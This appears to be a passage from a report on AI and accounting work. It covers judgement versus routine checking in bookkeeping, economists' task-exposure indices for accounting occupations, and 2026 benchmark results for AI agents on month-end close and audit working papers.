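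| Reading a scrawled cheque | For posting it, not for reading it | Structured | Prediction | No |
| Repair or improvement to a roof | Only if the company has set a limit | Semi-structured | Mostly prediction | In part |
| Tracing a difference of 90 | Only if the company writes off small sums | Semi-structured | Both | In part |
| Choosing materiality | Only for the arithmetic | Unstructured | Judgement | In part |

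All four agree only on the matching of bank lines.

### Thirty exceptions in a thousand

Even if everyone agreed on the definitions, the judgement might be scattered through the checking in small amounts. Suppose the wholesaler has 1,000 transactions to match in a month, and 30 of them are exceptions. An ordinary match takes 12 seconds, and an exception takes 20 minutes.

| | Items | Minutes each | Total minutes | Share of time |
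|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary matches | 970 | 0.2 | 194 | 24% |
| Exceptions | 30 | 20 | 600 | 76% |
| Total | 1,000 | | 794 | 100% |

Software that did every ordinary match without using any staff time would handle 97 per cent of the items but save only 24 per cent of the time. A seller could truthfully advertise the 97 per cent, but a finance director who planned staffing around it would have far too few people. Halving the number of exceptions, perhaps by persuading suppliers to quote order numbers, would save 297 minutes, half as much again as automating all the matching. These results depend on the times assumed. If exceptions took about six and a half minutes each, the two kinds of work would take equal time, and if they took less, the ordinary matches would take longer than the exceptions.

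Only part of the 600 minutes is judgement, though. Most of the 20 minutes for each unmatched payment may go on finding the delivery note, emailing the supplier and opening last month's file. If deciding what to do takes five minutes, judgement comes to 150 minutes out of 794, or 19 per cent. The time split alone can therefore support either side of the argument. People who think accounting is nearly automatable will count the search for documents as routine, while their opponents can reply, as Bonner does, that knowing which documents to look for is much of the skill. Whether a machine can do the searching is an empirical question, and the answer may differ between a missing delivery note and a disputed contract.

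In their 2019 chapter, Agrawal and colleagues speculate that machines will take over the most frequent situations, because somebody has learned the right action and can program it. Machines may also take over the rarest, because nobody knows the right action and a default rule works as well as anything else. People would keep the situations in between, which come up too seldom for anyone to have written a rule but often enough to be worth thinking about. In a ledger, the phone bill is a frequent item. A receipt that nobody can identify is a rare one, and the usual default is to put it in a suspense account, which holds items awaiting an explanation. The 30 exceptions are the disputed invoices and stale cheques in between.

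All of this assumes that the software picks out the right 30 lines. It flags the lines that break its rules, but an invoice for goods that never arrived can still match its purchase order. If two of the 970 ordinary matches are like that, nobody looks at them, because a strict division of labour sends the accountant only to the other 30. A person doing the matching by hand might notice that the supplier's address is the same as an employee's. It is unclear how often this happens, and a clerk spending 12 seconds on each line surely misses a lot. Still, this is the best reason to doubt that a company can automate the checking and keep all of the judgement, because some of the judgement consists of noticing things while checking.

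### Judgements that became rules

People who expect the role of judgement to shrink can point to a long history of decisions that experienced people used to make and that are now made largely by formula. Loan officers used to assess applicants in interviews. Credit scoring replaced much of that with points for things like past repayments and existing debts. Auditors used to rely on judgement to decide how many invoices to test, and statistical sampling gave them a way to calculate the number. If 5 per cent of a large set of invoices were wrong, the chance of finding no errors in a random sample of 59 would be less than 5 per cent. An auditor who tests 59 and finds no errors can therefore be 95 per cent confident that the error rate is below 5 per cent.

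Both examples still required some judgement, but less of it and in fewer decisions. A lender that earns 50 on a good loan and loses 950 on a bad one breaks even when the chance of default is 5 per cent, so someone has to work out those amounts before the lender can use the score. An auditor who can tolerate an error rate of only 2 per cent needs a sample of 149, instead of 59 at 5 per cent, and has to choose the rate because the formula doesn't determine it. But one person can make that choice for thousands of invoices, and the firm no longer needs experienced staff to choose each sample.

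Written methods shift work to less experienced staff in the same way. Prawitt (1995), in *Staffing Assignments for Judgment-Oriented Audit Tasks*, ran an experiment with managers from audit firms with and without highly structured methods. Managers at the structured firms assigned less experienced auditors to perform and review the same judgement-oriented tasks. When the client's circumstances became more complex, managers at the unstructured firms chose more experienced auditors, while those at the structured firms turned to specialists. How much judgement a task required thus depended partly on the employer's written methods.

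Machine learning can move the line between judgement and checking without anyone writing down rules. Agrawal and colleagues define judgement in the 2018 paper as an intervention that people cannot describe in advance, but they admit that this definition holds only at a fixed moment. Each time a person overrules the machine, the correction becomes data, and after enough corrections the machine can predict what the person would have done. They see three limits: some events are too rare to learn from, privacy keeps some data out of reach, and workers have a reason to sabotage the training of their own replacement. However, events that are rare for one company can be common across a software provider's customers. The wholesaler may replace part of its roof once in thirty years, while a software company with fifty thousand business customers would see several roofing invoices a day.

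There is also a case for turning some judgement into routine checking. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) draws on the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who found that expert intuition is valid where the environment has regularities to learn and the expert has had long practice with feedback. The paper adds that expertise becomes most reliable once people turn it into structured, explicit procedures. If an accountant's decisions on repairs vary from month to month, the company may lose nothing of value by replacing them with a rule.

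Economists disagree about where this process ends. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2025), in *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind*, treat AI tools as substitutes for skill in carrying out work and as possible complements to judgement, which here includes spotting opportunities to start or improve a process. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) criticises their work for treating the limit on automation as fixed. It argues that the limit depends on measurement, with machines taking over work as people find ways to record it as data, and expects the lasting constraint to be verification, or checking what the machines produce.

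Accounting gives some support to the argument about measurement. When an accountant decides that a deposit is in transit, the bank confirms or refutes it within days, and a machine can learn from thousands of such answers. An auditor who sets materiality at 60,000 instead of 20,000 will usually never find out whether that was the right choice, and neither will someone who writes off a difference of 90. For decisions like these, a machine has little to learn from except what other accountants did, and Kahneman and Klein's test gives no strong reason to trust the accountants' intuition either.

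## How do economists measure which tasks AI could take over?

Asking workers about their tasks one at a time, as the decision-aid researchers did with auditors, would take far too long for a whole economy. Economists instead start from O*NET, which lists the tasks of 923 US occupations. They score each task for how much a given technology could help with it, then combine the scores into one number for each occupation, called its exposure. Exposure measures how much of a job's work the technology could speed up or take over, whether or not anyone uses it that way.

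The arithmetic is simple, and most of the disagreement comes from how economists score tasks. Over about twenty years they have changed the questions they ask about each task and who answers them, so accounting jobs have received very different scores.

### From a grid to a formula

Autor, Levy and Murnane, whose 2003 definition of a routine task is still the usual one, classified tasks as routine or non-routine and as mental or manual. In an accounts department, posting the phone bill is routine mental work, and settling a disputed invoice is non-routine mental work. Feeding paper invoices into a scanner is routine manual work, and counting stock on crowded shelves is non-routine manual work. They argued that computers replace people in routine tasks and make them more productive in non-routine mental ones. Gupta and Kumar (2026) write in *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement* that this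 classification "organized a generation of labor economics". It gave the direction of computers' effect on each kind of work but no figure for a whole job.

Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne estimated the probability that a machine could do the whole job for each of 702 US occupations. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (Steele and Cruz, 2026) describes their method. Frey and Osborne first labelled 70 occupations by hand as open to full automation or not. They then trained a statistical model to predict those labels from nine O*NET ratings of things that machines did badly, such as persuasion, originality and finger dexterity, and applied it to the rest. The probability was 0.94 for accountants and auditors and 0.98 for bookkeeping clerks. The study became famous for its finding that 47 per cent of US jobs were at high risk of automation.

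Four of the nine ratings measure social skills, two measure creativity, and three measure dexterity or awkward working positions. None measures the kind of judgement accountants use. An accountant who weighs evidence all day without persuading anyone or using much dexterity would look easy to automate, which probably explains the 0.94.

Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn objected that people with the same job title do different things. Suppose 100 bookkeepers share a title that is rated high-risk, so all 100 count as at risk. If researchers instead score each person's own tasks, the 85 who also deal with customers or train colleagues may fall below the high-risk threshold, leaving 15. When Arntz and colleagues scored work this way, the share of jobs at high risk fell to between 9 and 14 per cent across the rich countries of the OECD, according to Gupta and Kumar. People usually quote the 9 per cent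 figure. Most researchers have since scored tasks rather than job titles.

Economists do not agree on how to score tasks for exposure to AI. Michael Webb compared the wording of task descriptions with the titles of AI patents. Edward Felten and colleagues asked 2,000 online workers which human abilities ten AI applications could help with. Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues used 23 criteria, one of which lowered a task's score if mistakes would have serious consequences. Steele and Cruz compared six such measures and found large differences, although those published since 2020 all rate better-paid occupations as more exposed. Clerical and factory work had appeared more exposed under the grid.

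The measure that most later work uses came from Tyna Eloundou and colleagues, who published it in 2023. They had human raters and GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest language model, judge whether AI could halve the time a task takes without lowering the quality of the result. Each task received one of three main labels:

- E0: AI could not halve the time.
- E1: a general-purpose AI system could do it alone.
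- E2: AI could do it only with additional software built around the model.

A fourth label, for tasks where the AI would need to work with images, carries the same weight as E2. The occupation's score is then

exposure = E1 + 0.5 × E2,

where E1 and E2 are the shares of the occupation's tasks with those labels. If an occupation has ten tasks, of which four are E1, three are E2 and three are E0, the score is 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.55.

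### What accountants and bookkeepers score

*AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues, 2026) lists the Eloundou scores of all 923 occupations and the number of tasks each score is based on. The scores run from 0 for dishwashers to 1 for mathematicians. Accountants and auditors score 0.55.

Every task contributes 0, 0.5 or 1, so the last column of the table can give a range for how many E1 tasks could have produced each score.

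| Occupation | Tasks listed | Score | Tasks that AI alone could halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bookkeeping, accounting and auditing clerks | 30 | 0.783 | 17 to 23 |
| Tax preparers | 12 | 0.625 | 3 to 7 |
| Accountants and auditors | 30 | 0.550 | 3 to 16 |
| Treasurers and controllers | 22 | 0.477 | 0 to 10 |
| Financial and investment analysts | 26 | 0.462 | 0 to 12 |

The order fits the usual picture of the profession, with clerks at the top and controllers well below them. The clerks' score is fairly informative, since at least 17 of their 30 tasks must be E1. The accountants' score is much less so. Their 16.5 points could come from 16 tasks that AI speeds up by itself and one that needs extra software, which would leave 13 tasks on which AI has no large effect. They could also come from 3 tasks of the first kind and 27 of the second, in which case AI could help with all 30 once somebody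 had built the software. Frank and colleagues read the score as the share of an occupation's tasks that are exposed, but this is only approximate because tasks that need extra software count as half a point.

The accountants' figure also averages across the different jobs that share their O*NET code. GPT-4's judgements date from 2023, and economists were still using the scores in 2026, although AI systems can now do far more than the one Eloundou and colleagues considered.

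### Tasks are not hours, and exposed work is not always routine

The accountants' 0.55 and the 40 to 55 per cent of the week that planning teams spend on data measure different things, so neither figure confirms the other, even roughly. One reason they differ is that O*NET lists tasks but not the hours people spend on them.

Suppose a staff accountant at the kitchen equipment wholesaler works 40 hours on five tasks.

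| Task | Hours | Score | Hours × score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching bank and card lines | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| Coding supplier invoices | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| Recording accruals | 6 | 0.5 | 3 |
| Investigating exceptions | 8 | 0.5 | 4 |
| Counting stock in the warehouse | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 40 | 3 | 27 |

The average across the five tasks is 3 ÷ 5 = 0.60, or 27 ÷ 40 = 0.675 when weighted by hours. A colleague who does the same five tasks on messier accounts might spend 4, 4, 10, 12 and 10 hours on them, for a weighted average of 19 ÷ 40 = 0.475. Both would score 0.60 on an index that weights every task equally.

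A score of 1 means that AI could at least halve the time a task takes, so neither figure is the share of the week that AI would save. If AI cut the time by exactly half, the first accountant would save 10 hours of a 40-hour week on the two fully exposed tasks, and another 7 on accruals and exceptions if the company bought suitable software. That is 25 per cent of the week, or 42.5 per cent with the software, although the accountant's score is 0.675.

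Counting tasks without weighting them is reasonable for ranking hundreds of occupations, because the weights hardly change the results. Steele and Cruz note that Eloundou and colleagues, and the Anthropic economists who later built on their scores, got similar results with different task weights. When Steele and Cruz recalculated Brynjolfsson's measure with and without weights for importance, the two versions had a correlation of 0.986. Weighting matters more for estimating how much of one accountant's week AI could take over, but the available weights are not good enough for that. They come from surveys of how often people do a task, or from an AI model's estimate of the time it takes, rather than from timesheets.

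A list of tasks can also leave work out. Henseke, Davies and colleagues (2026), in *Nine Raters, One Index*, built an index for Britain from a survey in which workers rate the importance of up to 44 activities. They estimate that those activities account for only about a third of working hours, and the index treats the rest of the job as similar to them.

The second reason is that exposure has little to do with whether a task follows rules. Counting stock follows clear instructions, but the accountant in the example scores zero on it because a chatbot cannot walk round a warehouse. Explaining to the managing director why profit fell takes judgement, but much of the work is drafting, which AI does quickly. Henseke and colleagues found that reading and writing long documents were among the most exposed activities in their survey. Senior managers, professionals and technicians were at the 69th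 percentile of exposure on average, against the 14th for machine operatives and the lowest-skilled jobs. Professionals score highly even though their jobs are not the most routine in Britain. A high score for accountants shows that much of their work consists of text and figures that a language model can handle, and part of that work is judgement.

### How much depends on the scorer

Most recent indices use AI models to score tasks, because having people read nearly 19,000 task descriptions is slow and expensive. The results can depend heavily on which model is used. Henseke and colleagues gave nine models from three companies the same instructions and the same 1,100 combinations of activity and occupation. The share of British jobs with a score above 0.5 ranged from under 0.1 per cent to 38 per cent, depending on the model.

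The models agreed much more closely on the order of jobs. The rank correlation between any two of them, which is 1 when two orderings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated, ranged from 0.74 to 0.92. Changing the threshold also had little effect on the order. Henseke and colleagues counted a task as exposed if AI could save a quarter of the time, and when they raised this to a half, the share of jobs above 0.5 fell from 29 to 4 per cent while the ranking barely changed. It is therefore fairly safe to claim that bookkeepers are more exposed than electricians, but the percentage of jobs counted as "highly exposed" depends heavily on the model and the threshold.

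Running the same model twice made little difference, but moving from one version of Google's Gemini to another changed the ranking about as much as moving to another company's model. Researchers who score with a single model should therefore expect their results to shift when they upgrade it. Averaging over several models made the ratings more reliable. On the study's reliability measure, where 1 is perfect, one model's ratings scored 0.75 and the average of all nine scored 0.96.

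However, averaging cannot remove an error that all the models share. Henseke and colleagues point out that the models' training data probably include the public discussion of which jobs AI threatens. Accounting has appeared on lists of automatable jobs for years, so a model that rates reconciliation as highly exposed may partly be reproducing those lists. The index contains some independent information, since it predicts fairly well which British workers report using AI. But this test can't rule out a shared bias, because workers have heard the same discussion and it may affect what they call AI.

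The weight of 0.5 on E2 tasks is a separate problem because researchers chose it rather than measured it. Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Who Counts as Exposed?*, rescored all the O*NET tasks with seven openly available models. They updated the instructions to describe a 2026 system that can browse the web and work in ordinary office software. They also supplied recent news and research about AI, and told each model to break the task into steps and base its label on the steps that take most of the time. They then calculated how many US workers are in occupations that score above 0.5 under different E2 weights. The table gives the results in millions.

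| Weight on E2 tasks | 2023 scores | 2026 scores | 2026 scores, adjusted to Claude use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (AI alone) | 5.5 | 13.9 | 8.6 |
| 0.5 (the usual choice) | 36.2 | 39.0 | 30.1 |
| 1 (software counts in full) | 74.1 | 48.7 | 45.0 |

The 2023 scores give anywhere from 5.5 million to 74.1 million exposed workers for the same AI capabilities. The 2026 scores vary less because the newer models put only 12 to 24 per cent of tasks in E2, compared with 41 per cent in 2023, including tasks that need image software. Compared with GPT-4, the newer models mostly rated more tasks as ones AI could do alone and fewer as exposed because of software that did not yet exist.

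The weight given to E2 tasks can decide whether accountants score above 0.5. Depending on how their 30 tasks are labelled, their 2023 score would be between 0.10 and 0.53 with a weight of 0, and between 0.57 and 1 with a weight of 1. Bookkeeping clerks score above 0.5 at any weight. The 2026 instructions give cleaning a spreadsheet as an example of an E1 task and put work that needs reliable access to a company's internal databases in E2. Much ledger work needs that access. But accounting software with built-in AI is already on sale, and Choi and Xie studied firms that use it, so a weight of 0.5 probably understates how much of this work AI can reach in a firm that has bought such software.

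Mouchel and colleagues put business and financial occupations, the group that includes accountants, at 0.55 after adjusting the scores to reflect actual use of Claude, Anthropic's AI model. That is slightly above the group's 0.52 under the 2023 scores. Office support, which includes bookkeeping clerks, is among the groups that fell furthest. The adjustment may account for some of that fall, because it gives more weight to the models whose scores best match Claude use. Claude's users do little or nothing with most O*NET tasks, so the model with the lowest scores received half the weight. Mouchel and colleagues recommend the unadjusted version to anyone who wants to know what AI can do. They also acknowledge that they did not have people who do the jobs check the labels.

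### Costing a task step by step

A single label for a whole task can hide the steps that AI does not help with. To find these steps, Wan, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Evaluations of Language Models*, had an AI model play a worker in an interview. The simulated worker first describes an employer and a job, then breaks a task into steps and estimates the minutes for each. It then reads a chatbot's actual answer to a request from that kind of worker and estimates how many minutes the chatbot would save at each step. The researchers ran the interview three times per task and took the median.

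In one example, a simulated programmer designing software to reconcile ledger entries estimated that the core matching logic would take 45 minutes, of which AI would save 25. Reading through the company's existing system would also take 45 minutes, but AI would save only 10. For a restaurant host taking reservations, the older kind of scoring estimated that AI would save 80 to 100 per cent of the time. The simulation estimated 0 to 25 per cent, because a chatbot without a connection to the booking system can do little about a waiting list.

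The simulation found that in 46.6 per cent of 857 occupations, AI could save at least a quarter of the time on at least half of the tasks. Scoring by a fixed list of AI capabilities gave 68.7 per cent. The gap suggests that people who judge a task from its one-line description tend to overlook the difficult steps. After physical work, Wan and colleagues found obstacles including live interaction, real-time monitoring, privacy and access to proprietary systems. An accountant would expect the last two, since client records are confidential and kept in software that an outside chatbot can't open.

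The minutes are still a model's estimates, not timings of real workers. The study also covers only chatbots, so it doesn't measure how much time AI saves when it has direct access to the ledger. The 46.6 per cent figure is better read as a correction to the older scores than as an estimate of what the newest systems can do.

### Predicted exposure and actual use

AI companies can check these predictions against what people use their products for. In March 2026 Anthropic published a measure called observed exposure. A task counts only if Eloundou and colleagues rated it E1 or E2 and it appears often enough in work-related use of Claude. Tasks that people hand over to Claude entirely count fully, and tasks they work on with Claude count half. Anthropic then averages the tasks, weighting each by the estimated time it takes. If a clerk spends 60 per cent of the week on a task that others hand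 over entirely, 20 per cent on one that others work on with Claude, and 20 per cent on one that nobody uses Claude for, the clerk's observed exposure is 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.70.

Actual use falls well short of the predictions. In computer and mathematical occupations, AI could in theory help with 94 per cent of tasks, but actual use of Claude covered 33 per cent. The theoretical figure for office and administrative jobs is 90 per cent. Data entry keyers, who mainly read documents and type in their contents, reached 67 per cent. Of the occupations with published figures, theirs is the closest to bookkeeping. Anthropic also names financial analysts among the most exposed occupations, although they have the lowest Eloundou score of the five accounting and finance jobs above. One possible reason is that analysts do much of their work in documents and code that they can paste into a chatbot, while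 bookkeepers work inside accounting software.

The 67 per cent figure shows that some people regularly use Claude for this work. It does not mean that Claude does two-thirds of the data entry in the United States, and it does not measure how many people in the occupation use Claude. Mouchel and colleagues explain that a task needs only 100 observations, or about 0.0025 per cent of the traffic, to pass the test for sufficient use.

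Wan and colleagues found the same gap with their simulation. Of the 7,159 tasks on which they predicted AI would save at least a quarter of the time, 79.4 per cent had little or no Claude use. One example is a form of bookkeeping. They predict that AI could help online merchants calculate revenue and expenses, partly by reconciling bank statements with payment processors' records, but few merchants seem to use Claude for it.

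Anthropic suggests that legal constraints, the need for specific software and the need for people to check the output slow adoption. All of these apply to accounting. Another explanation is that Claude's data doesn't include some of the use, such as when an accountant's bookkeeping package sorts transactions with another company's model. OpenAI has published figures on how people use ChatGPT at work, but only for 41 broad activities, such as getting information and making decisions, which can't be traced to accounting tasks.

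These comparisons are also about a year old. Anthropic's measure uses Claude traffic from August and November 2025, according to Steele and Cruz, and both the models and their number of users have grown since.

Observed use is also an imperfect test of the predictions. Anthropic's measure excludes any task that Eloundou and colleagues rated E0, so it cannot detect exposed tasks that they missed. Some use saves little time. Of the 1,288 tasks that people use Claude for, Mouchel and colleagues' adjusted index rated 304 as unexposed. Most of these tasks involve some drafting, but their main difficulty lies elsewhere. For example, an auditor who asks Claude to tidy the wording of a memo on materiality would add to the usage figures for that task without handing over any of the judgement.

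### Exposure is not a forecast of job loss

Mouchel and colleagues say the main ethical risk of an exposure index is that people will read it as a forecast of displacement and use it to make decisions about individual workers. The index does not measure demand for the work, the cost of checking AI's output, or what employers do with the time saved. It also does not distinguish expert tasks from simple ones, although the economists David Autor and Neil Thompson argue that the effect on pay and jobs depends on which kind AI takes over. Frank and colleagues found that unemployment risk in exposed occupations began rising in early 2022, months before ChatGPT was released, so a link between exposure and job loss may have another cause.

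The wholesaler's accountant could save ten hours a week on matching and coding. The accountant's exposure would be 0.675 whether the company used those hours to chase late payments, which nobody has had time for, or merged the job with a colleague's and employed one fewer person.

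## How well does AI now do accounting work?

Benchmarks test AI more directly than exposure scores, which are predictions. Researchers give models a fixed set of tasks and mark the results. Several benchmarks from 2026 use the ordinary work of bookkeepers, staff accountants and junior auditors. The best models now do most of a typical task correctly but often leave at least one mistake, and they are much more reliable on some kinds of accounting work than others.

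### A simulated month-end close

*APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 160 tasks in ten invented companies, each at a month-end close. The benchmark comes from Mercor, which makes tests and training data for AI developers, and Ramp, which sells finance software. Forty-two accounting experts with a median of 11 years' experience wrote and solved the tasks. The models worked as agents, opening files, running calculations and using a simple accounting package step by step before answering. A task required 7.5 files on average, and the request usually didn't name them. The companies' files also contain deliberate contradictions.

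The experts wrote an average of 13.7 pass-or-fail criteria for each task, such as whether the answer gives the right total for a set of bills. Another AI model marked the answers, and it agreed with the majority of three human experts on 97.1 per cent of the criteria they checked. The main score is the share of criteria met, averaged over three attempts at each task. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 came first with 56.4 per cent, followed by Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 with 52.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with 51.5.

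A reconciliation that is 56 per cent right is of little use to a controller, so it also matters how often a model gets everything right. Claude Fable 5 met every criterion on 9.5 per cent of attempts. No model got more than 2.6 per cent of the tasks fully right on all eight of its attempts, and on 58 per cent of the tasks no model was ever fully right. Human experts did far better. To check the tasks, Benchek and colleagues gave 20 of them to experts who had not seen them before, and the experts' answers agreed with the reference answers on 19 tasks and on 273 of the 276 criteria.

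The 56.4 per cent comes from tasks chosen to be hard, so it is not the share of accounting that AI can do. Leading models scored consistently high on the original 599 candidates, so the researchers kept only the companies on whose tasks three of those models did worst. The models would presumably score a good deal higher on ordinary close work, but the paper doesn't give a figure for that.

| Kind of task | Tasks | Claude Fable 5 | Muse Spark 1.1 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
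|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconciling two records | 61 | 59.4% | 52.8% | 55.3% |
| Entering transactions, bills and invoices | 26 | 58.6% | 57.9% | 52.4% |
| Explaining changes from the budget or an earlier period | 28 | 56.8% | 57.2% | 50.2% |
| Supporting schedules and accruals | 45 | 51.0% | 46.4% | 46.5% |

Accruals, which often need an estimate, were the hardest kind of task for all three models. Otherwise, the models did about as well on work that needs judgement as on routine work. For example, they scored about the same on explaining why a figure has changed as on posting a bill, which takes less judgement. The selection of tasks may explain this, since it would have removed most of the easy data entry.

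Benchek and colleagues also varied how much computing each model could use on a task, from $1 worth to $50. Claude Fable 5, which is expensive to run, scored 11.8 per cent at $1 and 55.2 per cent at $50. Muse Spark 1.1 scored 47.2 per cent at $1 and gained only 4.7 points at $50, which put it within four points of Claude Fable 5. At the $50 limit, Claude Fable 5 used $32.36 of computing per attempt, a little less than the median US accountant earns in an hour, and Muse Spark 1.1 used $5.25.

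The results were also an example of Simpson's paradox, in which a trend reverses when the data are split into groups. Raising the limit raised the scores, but under any one limit, models tended to score lower on the tasks where they spent more on computing. This is probably because hard tasks take more computing and still go wrong more often, just as an accountant may spend longest on the messiest account and still make the most mistakes there. A firm that compared its cheap and expensive runs could wrongly conclude that spending more makes the work worse.

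### Auditors' working papers

*FinancialAuditBench* (Huang, Babu and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models on work that audit firms give junior staff. Most of the researchers work or have worked at Modus Audit, which supported the study. They invented six audit clients, with an average of 179 files each, and used protected statistics from real audits to make the figures realistic. In 45 tasks, an agent had to complete a working paper, a spreadsheet where auditors record their tests, evidence and conclusions. Each paper has about ten checks, based on reference answers that licensed accountants prepared or reviewed. It passes only if it meets every applicable check. The checks cover only a sample of each paper, so a paper that passes may still contain errors.

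Claude Opus 5.5 satisfied 95.8 per cent of the checks, and its papers passed on 69.2 per cent of attempts. The other models also satisfied more than 85 per cent of the checks, but their lowest pass rate was 27.5 per cent. These results mostly come from a medium setting for how long a model reasons before it answers. GPT-6 Astra's pass rate rose from 43.6 to 71.1 per cent at its highest setting, but each paper took 25 minutes instead of 8 and cost $8.27 instead of $2.96. The researchers didn't try the highest setting on the other models, so models available at the time could probably do better than 71.1 per cent.

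GPT-5.6 Sol came third in the month-end close test, and its pass rate here was 25 points below that of Claude Opus 5.5, so newer models would probably also beat 56.4 per cent on the close tasks.

The agents were also much faster than people. Auditors estimated that each working paper would take them 2 to 12 hours by hand, depending on the paper, while the median agent took 7 to 12 minutes. The estimates leave out senior review and correction, and Huang and colleagues conclude that, without corrective feedback, agents do not yet consistently produce papers that can support an audit conclusion.

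The agents' mistakes were concentrated in some papers. Claude Opus 5.5 attempted each of the 45 papers eight times, and passed 20 every time, 19 sometimes and 6 never. If each attempt had an independent 69 per cent chance of passing, only about two papers would have passed all eight times. An audit firm could therefore learn which papers an agent reliably gets right, but it would have to test this on its own clients and templates.

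In another 45 tasks, models had to find and correct the errors in working papers that other models had completed. Claude Opus 5.5 raised the pass rate from 28.9 to 62.2 per cent. Every model improved the average, but several did so by only four or five points, and some papers got worse.

Most of these agents worked directly on the files by running commands. In many firms they would have to use a program's screens with a mouse and keyboard. On eight papers for one client, GPT-6 Astra had a pass rate of 50.0 per cent using the screens and 54.7 per cent running commands. Using the screens took 283 minutes, compared with 65 for running commands.

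### Is the routine part easier?

Huang and colleagues report pass rates for each kind of working paper, which gives the best available comparison between routine audit work and work that needs more judgement. The table shows pass rates averaged over all eleven models, and its last column shows the share of checks that Claude Opus 5.5 satisfied.

| Working paper | Estimated time by hand | Average pass rate | Checks satisfied, Claude Opus 5.5 |
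|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness of journal entries | 2–4 hours | 94.5% | 100.0% |
| Accounts payable | 4–6 hours | 68.2% | 100.0% |
| Cash | 3–5 hours | 56.1% | 99.0% |
| Fixed assets | 2–4 hours | 54.2% | 95.8% |
| Debt | 3–5 hours | 52.1% | 99.9% |
| Testing of risky journal entries | 6–10 hours | 16.9% | 97.1% |
| Revenue | 8–12 hours | 7.6% | 87.6% |
| Accounts receivable | 6–10 hours | 4.2% | 89.4% |

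The order of the pass rates broadly fits the usual division between routine checking and judgement. To test completeness, an auditor checks that the client has handed over every entry, mostly by matching totals. To test risky entries, the auditor looks for any that could hide an error or fraud and decides whether the evidence for them is good enough. Revenue and receivables also require weighing a lot of evidence. However, the three papers with the lowest pass rates also take people longest, so these results can't separate the effect of judgement from the effect of length. Claude Opus 5.5 did nearly as well on risky entries as on cash, which suggests that the line between easy and hard papers moves as models improve.

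DualEntry, which sells accounting software, reports a similar gap on its test of 101 short tasks, each marked right or wrong. Its *Claude Opus 4.7 Dethrones GPT-5.4 on Accounting AI Benchmark* puts accuracy above 90 per cent on structured tasks and between 50 and 62 per cent on complex workflows. *GPT-5.4 tops AI accounting test but errors remain high* (Bacudo, 2026) gives the best overall score as 77.3 per cent in March 2026, and DualEntry's later *Elon Musk's Grok Beat ChatGPT & Claude at Accounting* (2026) gives it as 84.2 per cent. The same model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 38.6 per cent in March and 80.2 per cent on the later list, so either the test conditions changed or one of the results was wrong. The gap between structured and complex tasks is probably real, but the individual scores deserve little weight.

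Among routine tasks, coding transactions to accounts shows the clearest progress. In 2025 the software company Digits tested 19 models on 17,792 real transactions from small businesses, and none reached 70 per cent accuracy, according to Public Accountant's *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won't replace you (yet)* (2025). Digits' *Frontier Models Now Beat Human Accountants* reports a newer test, in which frontier models did better than outsourced accountants at coding the same 2,000 transactions, judged against answers set by a panel of professional accountants. Digits sells a competing system, but it had no obvious reason to exaggerate how well other companies' models did.

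Tests across the whole economy show a smaller difference. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) collected more than 60,000 ratings of AI answers to realistic written tasks. Raters with experience of the work counted an answer as a success if they thought a manager would accept it without edits. The success rate was 63.9 per cent in office and administrative support, the clerks' group, and 55.6 per cent in business and financial operations, the accountants' group. Both groups cover many other jobs. The figures also average over 41 models, none newer than the third quarter of 2025, so they are better evidence of the gap between clerks and professionals than of what AI can do now.

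OpenAI's GDPval compares models' work with that of human professionals in 44 occupations, but only five of the 220 tasks in its public set are for accountants and auditors, so the result on a single task would move a model's score in accounting by 20 points.

None of these tests covers the accounting work that depends most on judgement. The agents that completed audit working papers received the materiality threshold, the risk assessment and the list of procedures with the client's files, so someone else had already made those decisions. The month-end close test leaves out audit, tax and reports to outsiders.

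### What goes wrong

Agents that can run calculations now seldom fail at arithmetic. Benchek and colleagues took 74 low-scoring attempts by their three best models and had another AI model classify the main failure in each. None was a calculation error or came from misusing the software.

| Main failure | Attempts |
|---|---|
| Drew the wrong conclusion from the evidence | 22 |
| Selected or combined data in the wrong way | 16 |
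| Did not find the information | 10 |
| Ignored or misread an instruction | 8 |
| Misapplied a rule or failed to link sources | 8 |
| Reached a correct result, then dropped or contradicted it | 7 |
| Planned badly or did not correct an error | 3 |

Only the first row is clearly about judgement. In one case, a charity had $15,000 that it could spend only with the donor's written permission. Claude Fable 5 treated a report from the charity's own programme director as that permission and released the money. The second row is closer to the data work that the planning surveys call low-value. Better software around the model doesn't seem to prevent either kind of error. When the researchers replaced their simple setup with one that Ramp had designed to resemble its own systems, scores rose by an average of only 1.2 points.

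Matching totals can hide a problem in a reconciliation, as they did with the wholesaler's deposit in transit. In another example, a law firm had paid outside lawyers $23,500 for work on a client's case and booked the money as an expense when it should have recorded it as an advance. Muse Spark 1.1 compared the ledger account for such advances with the detailed list behind it. Both showed zero, so the model reported that the ledger needed no adjustment. It had found the lawyers' bills but had not opened the document with instructions on how to treat them.

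Models that have to add up the accounts themselves still make arithmetic mistakes. *FinBalance* (Tumpati, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 710 bundles of invoices, bank statements, contracts and other documents. The models had to write the journal entries, cite the documents that supported each one, and draw up a balance sheet. The best of them, GPT-5, got the balance sheet exactly right 46 per cent of the time. DeepSeek Chat did so only 6.7 per cent of the time, but this rose to 47.3 per cent when the researchers ran its entries through an ordinary ledger program, so it had often written good enough entries and then added them up wrongly. All six models are older than the leading ones in the other benchmarks, and any business can avoid this weakness by using ledger software to add up the entries.

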